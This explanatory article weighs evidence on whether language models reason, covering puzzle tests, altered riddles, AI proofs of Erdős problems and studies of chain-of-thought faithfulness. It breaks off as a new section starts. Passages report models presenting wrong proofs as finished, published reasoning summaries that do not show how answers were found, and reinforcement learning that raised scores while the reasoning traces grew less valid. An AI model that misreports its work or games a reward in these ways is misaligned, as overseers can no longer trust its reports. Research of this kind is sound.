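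*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves per prompt, and each new prompt started from the resulting position, so no reply had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from four disks on, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

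River Crossing results were very different when the researchers used only solvable cases. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, whereas the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and a boat that size. Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle requires no search. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout. The success does show that the model could keep up a simple routine for nearly 200 steps. No such routine works for four or five pairs in a boat for three, so the model had to find one of very few workable sequences.

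With the impossible puzzles excluded, the claim about River Crossing was too broad even for 2025 models. The findings that models failed early on the Tower of Hanoi and that written instructions did not help both held up.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting, the solution rule for Checker Jumping. In one method the model saw only the current position and wrote only the next move, and the researchers sampled answers until one led by three votes. In the second, whenever the first few answers disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves at a time, from the current position and the one before it, and the vote covered these overlapping forecasts. GPT-5.2 solved the following shares of puzzles:

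| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| One move at a time, with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Eight moves ahead, with voting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the row for single moves, a longer puzzle is not reliably harder than a shorter one. Pushkin and Abbé traced this to a few positions where the model gave the wrong move more than half the time, while it made almost no errors elsewhere. Majority voting cannot help at these positions because most of the votes are wrong. The positions differed from model to model, so they are not simply the hard parts of the puzzle.

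This is good evidence for the sceptics. A program that applied the rule would have no bad positions, so GPT-5.2, at least at low effort, was not applying the rule consistently. But in the second row, writing out the next few moves was usually enough to correct the model, so it is hard to say that it could not follow the rule.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a success of similar length on MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a file into a 128-bit fingerprint. A single wrong bit along the way spoils the result. A model with only about 5.5 billion active parameters directed 196 steps, each dependent on earlier ones, while other programs did the arithmetic. In a second version, a model also did the arithmetic, using a vote over repeated answers. Both versions depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its input.

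In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond some size. They treat a gradual decline as evidence of genuine reasoning and a sudden one as evidence of pattern matching. This inference fails because the accuracy of a model that gets 99% of moves right at every size would also decline suddenly, as a formula in their paper implies.

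Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no measurements and does not say what the quirk was. The re-tests described here did not include GPT-5.5 or later models, so they neither confirm nor refute his claim about those models. OpenAI's models have since solved an open problem in mathematics, but writing a proof is a different task from writing 255 moves without a mistake.

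Kambhampati interprets the same history differently. He told the magazine that Apple had found the limit of what the models' training covered, which he calls the inference horizon, and that newer models have extended that limit unevenly, probably without learning the underlying algorithms. If a model now solves every puzzle size anyone has tried, its scores fit both accounts. To distinguish them, researchers would have to test the model on much larger puzzles, give it enough room to write the answer, and record where it makes its first wrong move.

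### The "mirage" and what small models can show

Nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on, so a critic can attribute any success to similar examples in the training data, and a defender can hardly disprove it. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training a model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*.

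Zhao and colleagues trained a model to transform strings of letters. One rule shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that with a shift of 13 A becomes N. Another rotates the letters within the word, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. Accuracy dropped sharply when they tested the model on a rule it had not trained on, or on words of three or five letters after training on words of four. The model repeated patterns from its training, and added or removed characters to make a new problem fit the usual number of steps. Putting a few meaningless tokens in front of the word also disrupted it. The researchers called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" because it works only on problems close to the training data.

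The study shows that training can produce a model whose reasoning chains look right but generalise very badly. It is much weaker evidence that all training does so. If every word in the training set has four letters, "do this to a word" and "do this to a four-letter word" fit the data equally well, so the model may learn the narrower rule. A large model's training text contains the same operations on strings of many lengths, in various notations and with explanations, which excludes many narrow rules.

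Results on Apple's four puzzles are another reason not to assume that larger models will fail where small ones do. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on optimal solutions to all four. The best result on Blocks World was 97% on puzzles like those in training and 81% on puzzles outside that range. Every small model scored zero on River Crossing, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of the River Crossing cases it attempted.

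Zhao and colleagues included an example from a large model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, a Gemini model correctly wrote that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's reporter tried the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly. One question is weak evidence either way, but the small-model experiment would be more persuasive with a comparable test on a current large model whose training data is public.

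### Questions that only look familiar

Puzzles of growing size test both whether a model knows the method and whether it can carry it out many times without error. Short questions avoid mixing the two. An experimenter can keep most of the wording of a well-known question and change just enough to make the usual answer wrong.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, changed multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". If the question is 17 × 24 and the options are now 398, 418, 428 and "None of the other answers", a model that multiplies will find that 408 is missing and choose the last option, whereas a model that has only learned to associate the question with "408" will not find its answer among the options. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%. The drop was larger on public questions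 than on private ones, which suggests that the public ones were in some models' training data. A model's size did not predict how well it did, but models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others.

The change tests more than reasoning, though. On a factual question, someone may recognise the right answer without being sure that the three others are wrong, and the new version removes the answer they would recognise. Several large models also scored below chance. Ignorance alone would leave a model at about chance, so these models were avoiding the "none" option, which is a different fault from an inability to reason.

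Riddles give a cleaner test, because the altered version is easier than the original. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last "Friday" to "Monday", so that counting the days is enough. They gave 30 pairs of original and altered riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

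The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively. Nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from adding a clever twist that the question did not need.

The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue the text. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is hard to explain unless the models were retrieving some answers from memory.

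The study has two limitations. The comparison between people and models on real riddles is uneven, because the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew but could not do the same for the models. The models also ran with thinking mode off and had to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the study measures what they do without a long chain of thought. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach on most of the altered riddles.

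Scores from *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, suggest that a chain of thought helps unevenly. GPT-5.4 with thinking switched on did best of all the models on questions that depend on what a speaker means, at 80%. On questions about negation and exceptions it did worst, at 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 73%.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found the opposite problem, in which models reach the right answer by a poor method. According to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models scored very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Such a shortcut works as long as some incidental feature of the pictures coincides with the right answer. The score doesn't show whether a model used a shortcut or grasped the intended rule unless the test includes puzzles where the two lead to different answers.

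### People fail on variants too

If failing on a variant shows that a system does not reason, then people who fail on one do not reason either. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed Apple's study but conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that we build computers precisely to get beyond such limits. That is a fair standard for a product, but by relying on it he gives up the argument that failure proves an absence of reasoning.

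Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenes and a choice of two words to complete each one. Nearly everybody can say that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", but people and models both often got this wrong. People and models also did better when asked whether Milwaukee is still north of someone who turns around than when asked the same question about a painting.

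People averaged 71%. Carelessness doesn't explain their errors well, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them. The paper also cites an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes call 798 odd, which nobody takes as evidence that they don't know the rule.

The researchers then found neurons in the networks that responded to particular content, such as Chicago or a painting, and others that responded to the abstract structure of a scene. They disturbed the activity of each kind and found that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's.

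That finding is about how closely models resemble people, including in their mistakes, and it doesn't show which neurons make a model's answers correct. The distinction matters because the most accurate models resembled people less. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, while the model that matched people best, a 12-billion-parameter one from Google, scored only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan also couldn't disturb neurons in their human subjects. They base their conclusion that people also reason largely by matching patterns on similar behaviour, which can come from very different processes, as Block's lookup table illustrates.

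People reason, yet they also fail on variants of familiar problems, so failure on a variant cannot by itself show that a model does not reason. It can show that the model's success on the original problem depended on something specific to that problem. Sceptics have a stronger argument in the kind of failure. The altered riddles were easier than the real ones for people, as one would expect if they were reading the question, but harder for the models.

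Some failures come from too little attention to content. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments where textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. In classical logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. Most people would reject that inference, but the four reasoning models almost always accepted it. The models were nearly perfect where logic and everyday judgement agree, and tended to follow logic where the two disagree. Instructions to use common sense moved their answers only part of the way towards everyday judgement. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often came closer to it than the reasoning models did, in some cases even when both kinds of model had started from the same pretrained network.

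Here the models followed the form of an argument and ignored its absurd content, which is roughly what critics say they cannot do. This evidence is limited, because the study covers 200 items and only open-weight models, and its everyday verdicts come from the logic literature and expert annotators instead of a survey of ordinary people. The blue-car inference is also a stock example in logic courses, so a model could have learned the verdict along with the example. A test using an invented rule of inference, stated in the prompt and found in no textbook, would show whether models follow the form of an argument or recall a learned verdict.

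## What do solutions to unsolved problems show?

A model that correctly proves an open conjecture cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because no such proof existed. This reduces the usual worry about contaminated tests, but the model may still have read about every technique the proof uses. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that starts with a model reproducing a published solution. Towards the other end, the model recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

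The problem also has to be truly open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

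### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A finer grid gives more. In a large grid, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives about $6n$ pairs. Erdős used this idea to get $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent tends to zero, so the count grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for decades most mathematicians agreed.

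In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs reaches $2n$ only when $n$ is about $3 \times 10^{21}$, so drawing dots would have helped little in finding the construction.

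Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model used more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, and used established tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable ones exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who praised the result, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

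A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. A later project translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the original paper could cite.

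Anyone with the training can check the proof line by line, but there is much less evidence about how the model found it. OpenAI published what it called an abridged chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, this is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that the model had worked without Lean. Readers can't tell from the summary how many dead ends or lucky guesses came before the proof.

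### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement does not give the number it failed to solve. Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom fixed their list of problems before testing, so that failures could be counted. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

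Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An answer counted only if it was a proof or disproof in Lean that passed an automatic check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the researchers did not count it because it cost $405.

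They then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Over all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Astra's result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$ | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part is very nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
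| 126 | The sums of pairs from $n$ numbers have more distinct prime factors than any fixed multiple of $\log n$ | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for the number of links a network can have without containing some two-colourable pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both meet its condition, but the second has a smaller maximum. Astra proved that for large enough sets of $n$ numbers, the maximum can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes.

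Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the others. As in the pass@k tests, a few failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many from a large OpenAI release that month, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

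### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof.

One of these is a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. The new paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The result has a Lean proof, which an outside check reproduced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so the program is unlikely to have checked the wrong claim.

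Other results need more caution. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI results. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made that check for the manuscripts.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution.

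Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Reading them may be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

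OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another would overturn the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain puzzles. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate that hypothesis, are checking the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while five physicists examine it. Until outside experts finish checking these claims, they are weaker evidence than the unit distance proof or Epoch's five solutions.

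### How many attempts stood behind each success

Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's October release does come with a rough total of the problems given to its model, about 4,000. The 372 results amount to 9% of that total, and the claimed full solutions to about 6%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results that it considered significant, so the model's true success rate could be higher.

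Astra's benchmark score was 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a program that searched for formal proofs of 353 Erdős statements and found nine. The problems and budgets differ too much to rank these systems, but all of them failed far more often than they succeeded. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

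According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the October results from a single prompt. If so, mathematicians did not guide the model step by step. But the company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained.

It is harder to find out how often models present a wrong proof as finished. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are about 2% of the release, but that figure covers only faults found within a day. Epoch's test doesn't give a rate either, because the checker rejected wrong proofs and the model kept working until the money ran out.

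A project called First Proof comes closer. Its organisers are mathematicians who set research problems they have solved but not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five were probably correct, and one that had first seemed correct turned out to be wrong. So as many as half of the model's proofs in February 2026 may have been wrong. In the second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. These results give the share of problems solved but not the share of wrong proofs.

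### Known steps in new combinations

Kambhampati does not dispute these successes, and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". According to his "approximate retrieval" hypothesis, the model has absorbed so many examples of what proof steps look like that it can imitate them and stitch together a plausible result, which people or programs can then verify. He thinks models have improved so much in mathematics and coding because proofs and programs are either right or wrong, and so give clear training signals.

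Several of the results look like combinations of existing ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, uses one of the most familiar techniques in combinatorics, which is to count the same thing in two ways. Take a network with $n$ points and $m$ links. List its points in some order, and count the later points that have a link to the first one. Added up over all possible orders, the total is $2m(n-1)!$. An argument by induction shows that if the network does not contain a given tree with $k$ points, the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Therefore

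$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

A network with more links than that must contain the tree, as Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

Those who think language models reason can reply that human mathematicians also combine known steps, so if doing this is not reasoning, many published proofs did not require reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem.

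That answers the complaint about novelty, but Kambhampati's claim is about the mechanism, and more than one mechanism can produce a correct proof. His claim has more trouble explaining how the model picks the right pieces. Errors compound over a long proof, so loosely imitating proof steps would rarely produce a correct proof. But Astra solved two of the problems in all ten attempts, so it must have some dependable way of finding steps that fit together. If it retrieves steps based on whether they follow logically, "approximate retrieval" becomes hard to distinguish from reasoning.

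### What each view predicts

If models retrieve and stitch together existing work, they should first solve problems close to the existing literature. Many early successes fit this prediction. Bloom says they were obscure problems with straightforward solutions using well-known techniques. However, a system that reasons would also solve easy, neglected problems first.

Famous problems are more informative, because specialists have already tried the obvious approaches. Retrieval can explain the unit distance result fairly well, since the missing tools were in another field and a model's training data is broader than any mathematician's reading. It explains the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture less well, because specialists already knew the tools and had proved many special cases without finding the short general proof.

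The two views also imply different failures. Imitation should often produce text that looks like a proof but whose steps don't follow from one another, while a system with a sound method should make local errors that someone can repair. The sign error and the 14 revised manuscripts seem to fit the second pattern better. This only weakly supports the defenders, because OpenAI chose what to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

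Another case points slightly the other way. Outside researchers found that one of OpenAI's published proofs, in the theory of computation, also solved a harder problem than the one the model was given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report of 4 December. A mathematician who noticed this would normally claim the stronger result, though people also overlook consequences of their own proofs.

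If Astra solved problems by retrieval, it would succeed almost every time when its training data contained the right pieces and almost never otherwise. Its results are about that uneven, with ten successes in ten attempts on two problems and none in 172 attempts on 56 others. But a system that reasons would also fail repeatedly at problems beyond its ability, and nobody has independently measured how hard these 68 problems are.

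The repeated solutions give a better clue. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126. The proofs of problem 126 showed that the number of primes grows at least as fast as $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ or $n^{1/2}$, depending on the proof. A model that relied on one stored template would be unlikely to produce such different arguments, though Astra could still have assembled each from familiar parts.

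## Is the written chain of thought what produced the answer?

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Users tend to read the chain of thought as a record of how the model found its answer. That is right only if the chain helped produce the answer and is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model got there. Researchers test these two conditions separately.

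### Why extra tokens can help at all

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers, typically a few dozen to a hundred. Each layer works on what the layer below computed for this token and the earlier ones, so results only move upwards. A model that answers immediately therefore has to finish within that number of consecutive steps, however hard the question is. If it writes another token first, that token goes back in at the bottom, and the computation can continue through the whole stack again.

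Take five cups, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under A. Someone swaps the cups in these pairs of positions: 1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 1–2, 4–5, 2–3, 1–5, 3–4, 2–4, 1–3. A model with a chain of thought can write the row after every swap:

ABCDE → CBADE → CEADB → CEDAB → ECDAB → ECDBA → EDCBA → ADCBE → ADBCE → ACBDE → BCADE

The ball ends in position 3. Each new row depends only on the row before it and one swap, so computing it takes little work for a stack of layers.

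A model that answers at once has to combine all ten swaps within its layers. It can merge neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, which reduces ten to five, then three, two and one, in four rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A large network could plausibly handle ten swaps this way if it had learned to in training. But longer lists need more rounds and the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails for any given network once the list is long enough.

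Could some cleverer method avoid the problem? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that it almost certainly can't. They asked which yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve if it may write a given number of tokens before answering an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written first | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
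| About $\log n$ | At most $\mathsf{L}$, the problems that need only about $\log n$ of memory |
| About $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once, and some others |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Tracking five cups takes a machine with 120 possible states, one for each order of the cups. It is among the hardest problems for finite-memory machines, so no transformer can solve it at every length without writing anything, unless two classes of problem that theorists believe to be different are the same. With about one token per swap, a transformer can. (For four cups, circuits of fixed depth are enough.)

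For a chain of $t(n)$ tokens, the general result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with that chain, $\mathsf{TIME}$ is the set that a simple computer can solve in that many steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the left-hand part by constructing a transformer that simulates one step of the computer with each token it writes.

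Both parts assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The left-hand part also assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. In this form, a token gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest, and it cannot attend to itself. The construction also needs a slightly more general version of a standard rescaling step.

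Feng and co-authors showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related theorem by Li and colleagues. They proved that, with a chain, transformers with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grows.

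All these theorems are about what a model could do with some setting of its parameters. Training may never find that setting, and a real question may be short enough to answer without a chain. The theorems also don't require the chain to be readable. To track the cups, the tokens must carry the current order forward, but a private code with 120 symbols, one for each possible order, would work as well as "CEDAB".

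### Do the tokens have to mean anything?

A row of dots is an extreme case because it carries no intermediate results. The model can still use the extra positions to work on several parts of a problem in parallel, but it can't feed a result from its last layer back into its first. Dots should therefore help a little with some tasks but not with a long list of swaps.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models that could use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. But whether the dots worked depended heavily on training. When the researchers mixed dot strings with chains whose steps adapted to the problem, the dots brought no improvement on problems of length 12 and 14. At length 10, one model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the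 dots, so it was hardly using them.

Those models had trained on dots, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler also helps large general-purpose models that see it only in five worked examples in the prompt. On a task that involves adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots before the answer, and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. On a two-step question about the position of letters, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% with either kind of filler.

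Filler placed before the question had no effect, because the computation at each token can draw only on earlier text, so the model can't work on the question at dots that precede it. The gains from filler after the question are modest and come from short tasks with one or two intermediate values. They show that extra positions have some value whatever they contain, but not how much meaningful text in those positions would add.

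### Mazes with the wrong working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the contents directly by training models on working that belonged to other problems. Their problems were mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, and the working came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the open cell with the smallest value of

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It then adds that cell's free neighbours to the list of open cells. Each operation becomes one line of the trace, so a program can check whether a model's trace obeys the rules of A*.

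The team trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group saw each maze with its correct path only, another saw the A* trace as well, and a third saw the correct path with the trace of an unrelated maze. In a smaller experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model from Alibaba, on 50,000 mazes in the same three ways. These are the percentages of mazes solved by models trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, with one column for each method of generating the test mazes:

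| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
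| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

People usually summarise this study as showing that irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones, which is true for the models trained from scratch. Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83%, although none of the traces these models wrote was valid for the maze they were given.

With Qwen3-8B, however, training on swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on paths alone in four of the five columns, and lower than correct traces in all five. Three of the four drops relative to paths alone were under two points, but the fourth, on drunkard's-walk mazes, was 23 points. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%.

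Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone brought the same improvement, so the swapped traces don't explain it. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data may have included mazes, in which case the model only needed to learn the answer format.

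Swapped traces may have helped the models trained from scratch by serving as filler, like the dots. Or learning to write any A* trace may have helped the network learn which cells are neighbours and how distance works, which it would have learned too slowly from paths alone. The researchers favour consistency as the explanation. When they swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 65%, 62% and 60%, respectively. It was higher when the traces were all correct or all swapped.

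Models trained only on correct traces give better evidence about ordinary chains of thought, and their traces were not always valid either. When the Wilson-trained model solved familiar mazes, about 98% of its traces followed A*. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, the model solved 16%, and only about half of those solutions had a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path then raised one model's accuracy on Wilson mazes from 41% to 64%, while the share of valid traces among its correct solutions fell from 89% to 52%, as one would expect when the reward ignores the steps.

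Trace length was also a poor sign of difficulty. The Wilson-trained model solved five of 100 grids with open space between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

### Changing one step at a time

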